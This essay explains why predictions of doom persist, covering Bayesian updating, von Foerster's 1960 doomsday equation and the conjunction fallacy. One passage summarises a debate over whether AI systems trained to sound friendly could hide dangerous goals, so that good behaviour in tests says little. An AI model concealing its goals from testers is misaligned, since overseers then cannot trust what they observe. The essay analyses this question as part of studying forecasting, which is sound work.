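# Belief in catastrophe: why predictions of technological doom persist, and how a forecaster can avoid a fixed belief

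## What belief in catastrophe is, and what it means for a belief to be locked

Belief in catastrophe is the belief that a disaster large enough to end civilisation, or come close, is coming, usually within the believer's lifetime. People have held it about divine judgment, nuclear war, famine and intelligent machines, and it is common now. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* describes a survey in which about a third of the Americans surveyed expect the world to end before they die. Some of these fears are reasonable, since large disasters do happen. The puzzle is why some people keep believing a prediction of cataclysm after the evidence has shifted against it, and why some sceptics are just as hard to move when the evidence shifts the other way.

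Christian chronology has a long record of the first kind. Early in the third century, chronographers calculated that the world would reach its 6,000th year in AD 500, some three centuries later, when a thousand years of messianic peace would begin. A second reckoning put the year 6000 at AD 801, and later expectations centered on 1000, 1033, 1260, 1500 and 1533. Landes recounts in *End of the World, Religious and Philosophical Aspects of* that every date failed and people went on calculating. One exception was the Franciscan monk Salimbene, who wrote after the disappointment of 1260 that he had sworn to believe only what he saw with his own eyes.

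In most of these expectations God brought the end, but secular versions developed too. The historian Lisa Vox finds that a scientific account of the end took shape in the United States in the late nineteenth century, while conservative Protestants were developing their own, and that the two converged after 1945 on nuclear war and environmental destruction. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a sceptical history, dates the first popular fear of a technological end to the years after the First World War. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. After Hiroshima the fear centred on the atomic bomb. Fears of overpopulation followed, with a 1960 calculation that put "doomsday" in 2026 and then Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted mass starvation in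 the 1970s. The fear of intelligent machines was older, and robots had risen against humanity in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* A more technical version of this fear came in 1965, when, according to Moynihan's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), I. J. Good speculated that an AI able to improve itself would set off an "intelligence explosion".

### A forecast and a story

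A forecaster gives an event a credence, the probability they assign to it, from 0 to 1. They also set a date and name in advance some observations that would count against the forecast.

An apocalyptic narrative is a story in which the present age ends in a sudden upheaval that gives earlier events their meaning. "Apocalypse" comes from the Greek for "revelation". CDAMM, a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements, describes an ancient genre in which a human being receives a revelation from beyond the world, often including a judgment on the wicked. Moynihan distinguishes this kind of ending, which has a moral, from the modern idea of extinction, in which the universe carries on without humans and nobody learns anything from the event.

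Scholars disagree about how much of the religious moral survives in secular warnings. Wojcik (1997), in *Secular Apocalyptic Themes in the Nuclear Era*, holds that secular visions of doom usually drop the redemption and leave pessimism and absurdity. Rayner, in *Culture and the Credibility of Catastrophe*, argues that modern predictions claiming a scientific basis still include the old demand to reform before it is too late, or to build a better order afterwards. One of Wojcik's own examples fits Rayner's view rather well. The Society for Secular Armageddonism, a San Francisco group, ran a telephone "Hotline of Doom" whose recorded message listed deforestation, acid rain, AIDS, racism and nuclear proliferation, among other things, and called all of it proof of a "do-it-yourself apocalypse". The message left out God but kept the guilt and the habit of reading every piece of bad news as a sign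 of one ending. It gave no probability and named nothing that would count against the prediction.

The same claim can serve as a forecast for one person and as a story for another. Suppose Ines and Tomas both say that a solar storm will destroy the world's power grids before 2045 and that industrial civilisation will not recover. Ines, who works on transformers, gives this a credence of 0.1. She has written down that she will lower that number if the next moderate storm leaves the large transformers intact, and raise it if the storm burns some of them out. Tomas has no number. He sees the storm as a reckoning for a century of dependence on machines that few people understand, and he fits last winter's blackout and his neighbours' helplessness without their telephones into the same story. He calls it a reprieve when a moderate storm passes harmlessly, and says the collapse has begun when one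 destroys a transformer.

The two of them would give the same answer if asked whether they believe the claim, but different answers if asked what they would expect to see if it were false. Tomas may still be right about the storm, but if he is wrong, he has no way to find out before 2045.

### Steady state, transformation, catastrophe

Ines considers a catastrophe possible, and Tomas expects one. Catastrophe belief competes with two other outlooks. Steady-state belief is the expectation that the future will resemble the present, with no break in the main trends of ordinary life. Transformation belief is the expectation that technology will soon change human life beyond recognition, for good or ill.

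*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2025) plots all of them on one chart. US output per person has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the computer. The steady-state line continues that rate to 2050, with output per person doubling roughly every 37 years. A red line shoots upward, depicting a future in which machines can produce everything and scarcity ends. A purple line depicts human extinction at the hands of malevolent machines.

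The red and purple lines both start with machine intelligence growing until it overtakes human intelligence, and they differ only in the ending. Hopeful and fearful predictions often share a starting point in this way. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* covers the hope of a golden age and the fear of human destruction in one entry, because believers in either expect much the same inventions. The mathematician John von Neumann, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, spoke of accelerating technology approaching a point beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The remark leaves open whether what follows is better or worse. Someone can therefore go from hope to dread without changing their beliefs about how fast the technology is moving, and evidence that the trend is real doesn't alone show which ending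 is more likely.

Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), instead divides possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Extinction is a catastrophe and posthumanity a transformation, but recurrent collapse fits none of the three outlooks neatly, because civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. The simpler division into three outlooks better matches how people argue.

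The gap between the outlooks depends on the date. In mid-2025, Wynne and Derr saw little empirical reason to put much weight on either extreme, and thought it more reasonable to expect an extra 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year for a decade. In September 2026, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, modelled a much wider range for 2030. Under modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 percent a year, which would double it in five years. The paper assigns no probabilities to these scenarios, but they show what a steady-state believer and a transformation believer could each expect to see within a few years.

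People who look at the same technology often disagree about how it will develop. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disputes about whether AI will transform society are fundamentally about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the machines. If so, much of the disagreement is about which past cases to compare the present with.

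### How evidence moves a credence

A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable cases. The reference class is the set of past cases that someone chooses as comparable, and this choice can affect a forecast more than any later argument.

Ines's storm shows why. Suppose that records list fifty strong solar storms, none of which ended a civilisation, but that forty-five of them came before anyone had built a long-distance power grid. Only the five later storms resemble the one she fears. A simple way to estimate a chance from so few cases is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. From the same records, the rule gives 1/52, or about 2 percent per storm, if she counts all fifty storms, and 1/7, or about 14 percent, if she counts only the later five. Ines expects one strong storm before 2045, and her credence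 of 0.1 reflects a judgment that the five later storms are more relevant but that the full record also matters.

New evidence then moves the credence by way of the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

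**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

A credence of 0.1 means odds of 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. Ines thinks the next moderate storm has a 60 percent chance of burning out large transformers if the grids are as fragile as the claim requires, and a 20 percent chance if the claim is false. The storm comes and burns out the transformers. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9 and her credence rises to 0.25.

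If the transformers had survived, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The odds would have fallen to 1:18 and her credence to about 0.05.

Before the storm, Ines should expect transformers to burn with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24, and to survive with probability 0.76. The average of her two possible later credences, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.1, the credence she started with. The average would equal her starting credence whatever numbers she used. If burnt transformers would support the claim, then intact transformers must count against it, at least a little, so nobody can consistently plan to become more confident whatever happens.

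### When a belief is locked

A belief is locked when evidence that should change its credence no longer does. Mathematically, this can happen in two ways.

A person may hold a credence of exactly 0 or 1. A credence of 0 means odds of zero, which stay zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. A credence of 1 means infinite odds, which no finite ratio can bring down. Few people state such numbers, but someone who says "it is certain" or "it could never happen" and means it literally is claiming one of them.

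The other way to lock a belief is to misjudge the likelihood ratios while stating a credence that looks reasonable. Tomas reads a harmless storm as a reprieve and a harmful one as the start of the catastrophe, so he counts both as support. His neighbour Ruth, who is sure that the grids will always hold, makes the same mistake in the opposite direction. When transformers survive, she says that the system works, and when they burn, she says that engineers will now fix the weakness, as they always have. Either of them could honestly report a credence of 0.7 or 0.3 and never shift from it, except to grow more confident.

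Real cases are messier because several pieces of evidence arrive together. The war Baldwin had warned about came, and European civilisation survived it, which should have counted against his prediction. Palladium complains that the prophets of doom felt vindicated anyway. It points out that the Second World War killed about seven percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. That comparison is fair but leaves out the atomic bomb, which the war also produced and which was the kind of new weapon the prophets had feared. A person who weighed both the survival and the bomb could reasonably have become more worried about the following war. A person with a locked belief would have counted only one of them and ignored the other.

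It is also easy to accuse someone of a locked belief when they merely think an observation is uninformative. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of this kind of belief. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues write that millions of people use AI systems daily and rarely if ever catch one plotting murder, yet Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as weak evidence against their view. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

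Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so we should expect friendly talk whatever goals the system has. In Bayesian terms, they put the likelihood ratio close to 1, and an observation with a ratio of 1 *should* leave a credence unchanged. It would be a problem if they also counted misbehaviour as strong support while giving good behaviour no weight at all, though a bad result can legitimately count for more than a good one. Suppose that a system with dangerous goals misbehaves visibly in 5 percent of tests and a safe one in 1 percent. A single bad result then multiplies the odds of danger by 5, while a single good result multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. A hundred independent good results would cut the odds to about a sixtieth of their starting value. How far the odds should actually fall depends on whether the results are independent (a hundred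 conversations with one model are not), and on whether tests of weak systems are evidence about strong ones at all. These questions have answers, whereas Tomas can't offer any that do.

Poisoners and kind colleagues both bring cookies, so the cookies aren't evidence either way, and the credence that a colleague is a poisoner stays at the base rate, which is tiny. The rest of the disagreement is about the starting credence for dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think theory gives a high one, while Barnett and colleagues think it gives a low one.

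### Explaining a belief does not refute it

A person may come to believe in catastrophe because the story is satisfying, because friends believe it or because a prophet was persuasive, but none of these reasons shows that the catastrophe isn't coming. A 2008 Project Syndicate commentary on climate change comes close to ignoring this. It compares the Club of Rome's 1972 warning about resources and the scientific warnings about global warming to the biblical Flood, in which human wickedness sets off a disaster that it may already be too late to stop. It then concedes that climate change is a fact, which is true regardless of any resemblance to the Flood.

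Ben Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, follows the philosopher Hans Blumenberg in warning that the label "apocalyptic" is often used to discredit a view by associating it with odd religious beliefs. Jones also finds a plain logical error behind many claims that a secular view has religious roots. These claims assume that religious influence would produce images of catastrophe, and conclude from such images in a text that religion influenced it. By the same reasoning, a wet driveway would prove that it had rained, even if a neighbour's sprinkler could have wet it. Some scholars have seen an allusion to the Book of Revelation in George W. Bush's remark, after the attacks of September 11, that terrorists might burrow deeper into caves, but Jones suggests that Bush was referring to actual caves.

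A warning's form could still, in principle, be evidence against it if false warnings took that form much more often than true ones. There is reason to doubt that the difference is large, because anyone who warns of an avoidable harm, rightly or wrongly, has to say that present conduct is causing it and must change. Rayner finds the same moral demand in prophecy. The warning about chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer took this form, and it was correct. Industry replaced the chemicals. Hughes, in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, makes better use of the resemblance between warnings and prophecy. He treats it as a guide to characteristic biases, which can make people underestimate a risk as well as exaggerate it, and not as a reason to dismiss the risk.

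The same restraint applies to sceptics. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company, and they open their essay by reporting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They have an obvious motive to disagree, but that motive makes their argument about the likelihood ratios no better or worse.

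## How a trend line becomes a date for the end of the world

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues calculated a date for "doomsday" from population figures and one assumption about how people multiply. They fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity in mid-November 2026. That date has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) sets out each step of the calculation, so a reader can find the step that failed.

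### Two kinds of growth

Suppose that each person adds the same amount to the population every year, on average and after deaths. If a is that net rate, the population N grows at the speed

**dN/dt = aN**

and the solution is exponential growth, N = N₀e^(at). The population doubles every 0.69/a years, and that interval never changes. At 1 percent a year it is about 70 years, whether the world holds a million people or a billion. Exponential growth produces enormous numbers in the end, usually sooner than people expect, but on any given date the number is finite. An exponential curve therefore has no end date.

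In the 1960 model the rate itself rises with the population. Biologists often assume the reverse, because crowded animals compete for food, and the assumption works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ because they communicate. People can form coalitions and share discoveries until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. In the simplest version the rate is proportional to the population: if one billion people grow by 0.5 percent a year, two billion grow by 1 percent and four billion by 2 percent. Then

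**dN/dt = cN²**

where c is a constant. The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/N instead of N. By the chain rule, 1/N changes at the speed −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which is simply −c. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, along a straight line, and a straight line that slopes downward must reach zero. When 1/N is zero, N is infinite. If t₀ is the date when that happens,

**N = 1 / (c(t₀ − t))**

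This is hyperbolic growth: the growth rate rises with size, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The authors used a slightly more flexible rule, with the rate proportional to N^(1/k), and the same method of solution gives

**N = K / (t₀ − t)^k**

with a growth rate of k/(t₀ − t) a year.

Infinitely many doublings can fit into a limited time if each takes half as long as the one before. *1960*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2019), describes an invented world with 100 million people in AD 1. The population doubles over the first thousand years, then in 500 years, then in 250, then in 125, and so on. These intervals never add up to more than 2,000 years, so every doubling is over by about the year 2000.

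### Twenty-four estimates and a date

The authors found 24 estimates of world population that appeared to be independent of one another, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They chose the three unknown numbers by least squares, the standard method for making the squared gaps between a curve and the data as small as possible. The results were:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
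- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. That is a close match for a formula with three adjustable numbers over a period that included the fall of Rome, the Black Death and the Industrial Revolution. The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and the 13th was both a Friday and von Foerster's birthday.

Because k is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. About 67 years remained in 1960, so the next doubling should have taken about half of that, or 34 years, and the one after it 17. (With k = 0.990, the exact fraction is 0.503.) Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

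Von Foerster and colleagues also defended the curve by claiming that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own times, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These comparisons don't test the curve, because they measure each imaginary forecast against the paper's own date of 2026, which had not arrived. Later population estimates also undermine the claim. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) fits the years before 1700 with a slower curve that reaches infinity only in 3130. With those modern estimates, an adviser to Elizabeth I would probably have missed 2026 by about eleven centuries.

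### What the population did instead

The actual total below for 1960 comes from Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), and the total for about 1971 comes from *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018). Others come from the demographer Keyfitz's *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977) and Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997). The 2023 total comes from the World Bank series that Yakovenko uses.

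| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 |
| 1971 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1977 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the doomsday formula predicted. The formula gives plausible figures of 3.6 billion for 1975 and 6.9 billion for 2000, but it gives 26.6 billion for 2020, when fewer than 8 billion people were alive. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation started to become less accurate only around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

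The growth rate gave a much earlier warning. When k is 1, the growth rate equals one divided by the number of years left, so a single year's growth rate is enough to calculate a date. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner did roughly this in 1975. With 3.7 billion people and a rate of 0.5 percent for every billion, growth comes to 1.85 percent a year. One divided by 0.0185 is 54 years, which, counted from 1972, gives 2026.

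If the hyperbolic law holds, every year's growth should give the same date. The next table shows the dates that measured growth gives. The 1971 rate comes from an increase of 74 million in a population of 3.7 billion. The 1977 rate follows from Keyfitz's remark that the population would reach about 15 billion by 2050 if it kept growing at the same pace. The 2001 rate comes from the American think tank NCPA.

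| Year | Growth rate from the formula | Actual growth rate | Date of infinity from actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2021 |
| 1977 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2033 |
| 2001 | 3.8% | 1.2% | 2084 |

By 1977 actual growth had dropped below the rate in the formula, and the projected date had begun to move later by more than a year each year. The population stayed above the curve for well over a decade longer because it was already above it, and slower growth took time to close the gap.

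People who watched only the total population could therefore become more confident in a formula that had already stopped working. *Science* published James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987 (both titles appear in Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*). The 1987 title was correct about the total, but by then the formula required growth of 2.5 percent a year, while actual growth had been slowing since the 1970s from about 2 percent.

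Alexander puts the break earlier, calling 1960 the last year in which the equations held. That is too early for the total and the growth rate, which were both still above the formula's values in 1971, but about right for the acceleration. Shendruk notes that growth peaked in the 1960s, and under a hyperbolic law the growth rate can never peak.

### What the margin of error measured

The ± 5.5 years is how far t₀ could move before the curve stopped matching the population estimates, assuming that population really does follow a curve of the form K/(t₀ − t)^k and that the estimates scatter around it by about 7 percent. Twenty-four data points are enough to calculate that range, but they can't show whether population will keep following such a curve after 1958, since none of them comes from after 1958. If it doesn't, the prediction could be off by more than 5.5 years.

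A forecaster can account for both kinds of error by multiplying probabilities. A reader in 1960 might treat the 5.5 years as a standard error, which gives the explosion a 68 percent chance of falling inside the window if the law holds to the end. If the reader's credence that the law will hold is 0.05, their credence in an explosion inside the window, by this route, is 0.68 × 0.05, or about 0.03. Perfect historical data would raise the 0.68 to 1 and the result to 0.05. To go any higher, the reader would need a reason other than the precision of the fit to think that the law will last.

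Even within the model, the error was probably larger than 5.5 years. Yakovenko recounts that two other physicists, Johansen and Sornette, tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. They got k values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and all three curves fit decently. *Hominid evolution* (2010) has a curve that fits the same period well and diverges around 2040. *End of the world in 2026?*, a tutorial in which readers can adjust the curve, suggests trying 2100 with k = 1.17, which also looks reasonable. The effects of a later date and a higher k largely cancel out over the past, so curves that predict very different futures can fit the same data.

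There was also a simple proof that the law would fail before its end date. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which quotes at length from a news story in *Science*, reports that demographers objected at the time that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. They were right, but their objection ruled out only the last year and a half of the curve. The formula's doubling time doesn't reach nine months until the spring of 2025, when the predicted population is about 120 billion. A critic who wanted to reassure people needed a reason for growth to slow decades earlier, such as parents choosing to have smaller families.

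"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" acknowledges that its formula fails when run backward, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. It explains that the assumption about communicating people loses its meaning that far back. It treats extrapolating forward as safer, because the forecast goes only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That is true of the calendar, since 69 years is a small addition to 1,958. But in the model the growth rate depends on the size of the population, and by 2020 the formula gives nearly ten times as many people as in 1958, far more than at any point in the data.

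*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola as an approximation that holds only while the feedback from population to growth is weak. The feedback becomes strong as the curve approaches infinity, so the approximation fails before the predicted date.

An infinity in a formula may still be a useful warning. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) discusses the view that it signals a coming change of regime, in which the old pattern of growth has to give way to another. This is reasonable, but it leaves open when the change will come and whether it will be harmful. When population growth changed regime, it was largely because people had fewer children. The paper also warns about coincidences. In one fit, income per person became infinite in 2005, close enough to the 2008 financial crisis to look like a successful prediction.

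### A joke with a serious equation

Von Foerster probably never expected the world to end on his birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) told readers within weeks that he didn't believe in infinite population and wanted to draw attention to a trend that was heading for trouble. The paper's last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady, and says that this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half. (Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, although no such mechanism exists.)

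The tone still confused people. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026), a study of von Foerster's archive, describes a man who had trained as a magician and never broke character, even when he answered critics. Von Foerster and his co-authors had first planned for humanity to "choke" to death, then changed it to "squeezed". He was fooled himself when he wrote a withering reply to a letter that *Science* was about to print, and he had to rewrite it in a hurry after learning that the letter was a joke. Other readers were serious. A pregnant woman in Nova Scotia with two teenage daughters wrote asking him to help change the laws that kept women from limiting their families.

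A further reply to critics of the original paper appeared in *Science* in 1962 under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection works out what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The original paper's subtitle is a projection, because it says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia, and no later event could refute that. But the body of the paper also makes claims that are forecasts if taken literally. It concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations, and it says that doomsday can be predicted to within about ten years.

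The argument over how to read the paper has continued into 2026. Slashdot's extract quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who calls the equation's failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional periods of history. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, answers that Birchenall overlooks the humour. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and recalls that its purpose was to urge people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it. Rocha is probably right about what von Foerster meant, but Birchenall's warning still applies to anyone who uses the method seriously.

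### Expecting growth to level off can fail too

A forecaster who assumed that every rising curve flattens, and so always predicted a plateau, would have done badly for most of history. In the standard levelling-off model, proposed by the mathematician Pierre Verhulst, growth slows steadily as the population nears a fixed limit. Yakovenko finds that in the data from about 3000 BC onward, growth instead sped up over the long run. If the earlier, steady exponential growth had continued, about 0.2 billion people would be alive today, one fortieth of the real number.

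People who thought they had found the limit were often wrong over shorter periods too. Keyfitz mentions contemporaries in 1977 who believed the world's population had already peaked at 4 billion, because shortages of food and much else would prevent further growth. The population has doubled since then.

The ecologist Edward Deevey made a better forecast in 1960, the year of the doomsday paper. NCPA reports that he predicted the modern population surge would flatten out as two earlier ones had, the first after people developed language and tools and the second after they took up farming. Growth has slowed, as he expected, though the total is still rising. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak at a little over 10 billion people around 2080, according to Crooked Timber's *Occasional Paper* (2024). Deevey had much the same past to work from as von Foerster's team, whose curve fit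 the data impressively, but he drew on two cases in which an acceleration had ended.

Yakovenko's own forecast shows that choosing the shape of the curve is still difficult. He refits the hyperbola to the years from 1700 to 2000, and it predicts an infinite population in 2030, close to the original date. But after 2000, the plot of 1/N bends away from its straight line and never reaches zero. He describes the bend with a formula from quantum physics, which instead predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

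His new curve closely matches the data from 1700 to 2023, but the steep fall comes from the formula, which is almost symmetrical, so the decline mirrors the rise. The formula uses no data on births, deaths or ages. It implies a loss of 2.4 billion people in 32 years, starting half a century before the UN expects any decline. Crooked Timber put the world's population at about 8.2 billion in 2024, so the curve allows almost no further growth. Yakovenko points out that World Bank totals run slightly below the UN's, but that difference can't explain the fifty-year gap between the two peaks. The forecast for 2062 depends on the choice of curve, as the forecast for 2026 did, and the next few years will test it.

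### Whether the trend could start again

Alexander takes the failed equation more seriously than most of its critics. He thinks the feedback behind it was real: more people made more discoveries, discoveries produced more food, and more food supported more people. Economic output followed the same pattern. For thousands of years, the world economy took less and less time to double, on a path that would have taken output to infinity in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking, and growth settled at a roughly steady rate.

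In Alexander's account, the loop broke because people stopped having more children as they got richer. Machines took over much of the work that extra people would have done, but, he writes, "tractors can't invent things", so wealth no longer reliably produced more researchers. AI might restore the loop, because an economy that can spend its income on artificial researchers could again turn wealth into discoveries and discoveries into wealth. Growth would then accelerate until something else limited it.

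Alexander labels the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. Parts of it rest on reading graphs by eye after several transformations. One graph measures time as years before 2020. He admits this choice is arbitrary but says that plotting against the size of the economy shows a similar pattern.

Alexander and Yakovenko also disagree about the Industrial Revolution. Alexander, following Christiano, suggests that world output stayed on a single curve through it. Yakovenko finds a break in the population data around 1693, when the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, and attributes the break to fossil fuels. If Yakovenko is right, some of the acceleration came from a new source of energy, and more researchers might not be enough to bring it back.

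The hyperbola would return only if the growth rate kept rising as the economy got larger. If growth jumped to 15 percent a year, as in Jones, Sacher and colleagues' extreme scenario, and stayed there, the curve would still be exponential and would have no end date. In the 1960 equation, any positive link between size and growth rate produces an infinity, although a weak link puts it far in the future. The link disappears if discoveries become harder to make as fast as the number of researchers, human or artificial, increases. Alexander accepts that discoveries do get harder, and expects even a restarted loop to meet some other bottleneck eventually.

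## Why a detailed scenario seems likelier than it is

Alexander's case for a return to accelerating growth requires several conditions to hold at once. Spelling them out makes the outcome easier to picture, so it may seem likelier, even though each condition is one more thing that could fail.

The probability that A and B both happen can't be greater than the probability that A happens (the conjunction rule).

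**P(A and B) ≤ P(A)**

A deadly flood caused by an earthquake is less likely than a deadly flood from any cause, because a hurricane or a failed dam could also cause one. The probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one, whether or not the events are related.

### The flood and the earthquake

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule when they make forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of several events in 1983, on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more. Half the students judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that would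 drown more than 1,000 people. That July the researchers put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.

| Who judged | Event alone | Event with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Deadly flood: 2.2% | Earthquake and deadly flood: 3.1% |
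| Forecasters | Break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland and the break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Sharp rise in oil prices and the fall: 0.36% |

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual broke the rule, but the two groups' estimates were inconsistent. The forecasters who read about Poland gave an estimate more than three times as high as those who didn't. The inconsistency is larger than that ratio, because relations could also have broken down without an invasion. If half of all possible breaks would have involved an invasion, an estimate of 0.47 percent for both events implies 0.94 percent for a break of any kind, nearly seven times the other group's estimate.

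We can't tell from these numbers which group was further from the truth. The story about Poland may have led people to guess too high, or the other group may have guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was smaller for the oil question because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise.

Their main explanation is that people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are to happen, and answering the easier question raises their estimate for the harder one. A break in relations might have seemed 50 percent likely after an invasion. But if the invasion had a 1 percent chance, the chance of both was only 0.5 percent.

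Another of their experiments supports this. Of 115 students asked about a Mr. F., picked at random in a health survey, 58 percent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In a second version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G., whose age could not help explain Mr. F.'s heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29 percent.

### How well the effect has held up

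The best-known version of the experiment is about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85 percent told Tversky and Kahneman that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Expertise helped little in a medical version, where internists made the same error in 91 percent of direct comparisons. Training in statistics helped more. When the researchers put the two statements about Linda side by side, only 36 percent of graduate students with several statistics courses made the error.

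In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran a replication with 1,032 people and preregistered it, fixing their method before they collected data. One group estimated that 9.9 out of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and another that 18.8 were bank tellers and feminists. But a second character, James, the son of bohemian parents, produced no such effect. People guessed that 18.4 out of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists, which the rule allows. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the sketch of James called an artist to mind less strongly than Linda's called a feminist to mind, and conclude that the effect may be less robust than researchers had expected. Their replication used sketches of people, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts.

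People also make the error less often under some conditions. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that small incentives reduced it in the Linda problem, and that it became much rarer when participants could consult one another, especially in groups of three. Tversky and Kahneman cut the error rate in the heart-attack problem from 65 to 25 percent by asking for the number of men out of 100 instead of the percentage. When they also asked first how many of the men were over 55, the rate fell to 11 percent.

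Psychologists still disagree about the cause, and *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* calls the lack of an accepted explanation remarkable. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes that people reason according to probability theory but with random errors. In its experiment on everyday Irish weather, 49 percent of the judgments about pairs of events broke the rule. If nearly every snowy day is also cold, "snowy" and "snowy and cold" have almost the same probability, and a small random error can easily reverse their order. Random errors should mostly cancel in an average, though, so they explain the gap between the Istanbul groups less well. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people but not their errors about draws of poker chips, which suggests more than one cause.

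### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without an explanation of why it would happen. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the other students did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not differ. Asking students to explain the outcome as well had no additional effect, so Carroll attributed the effect of imagining it to how easily they could picture it.

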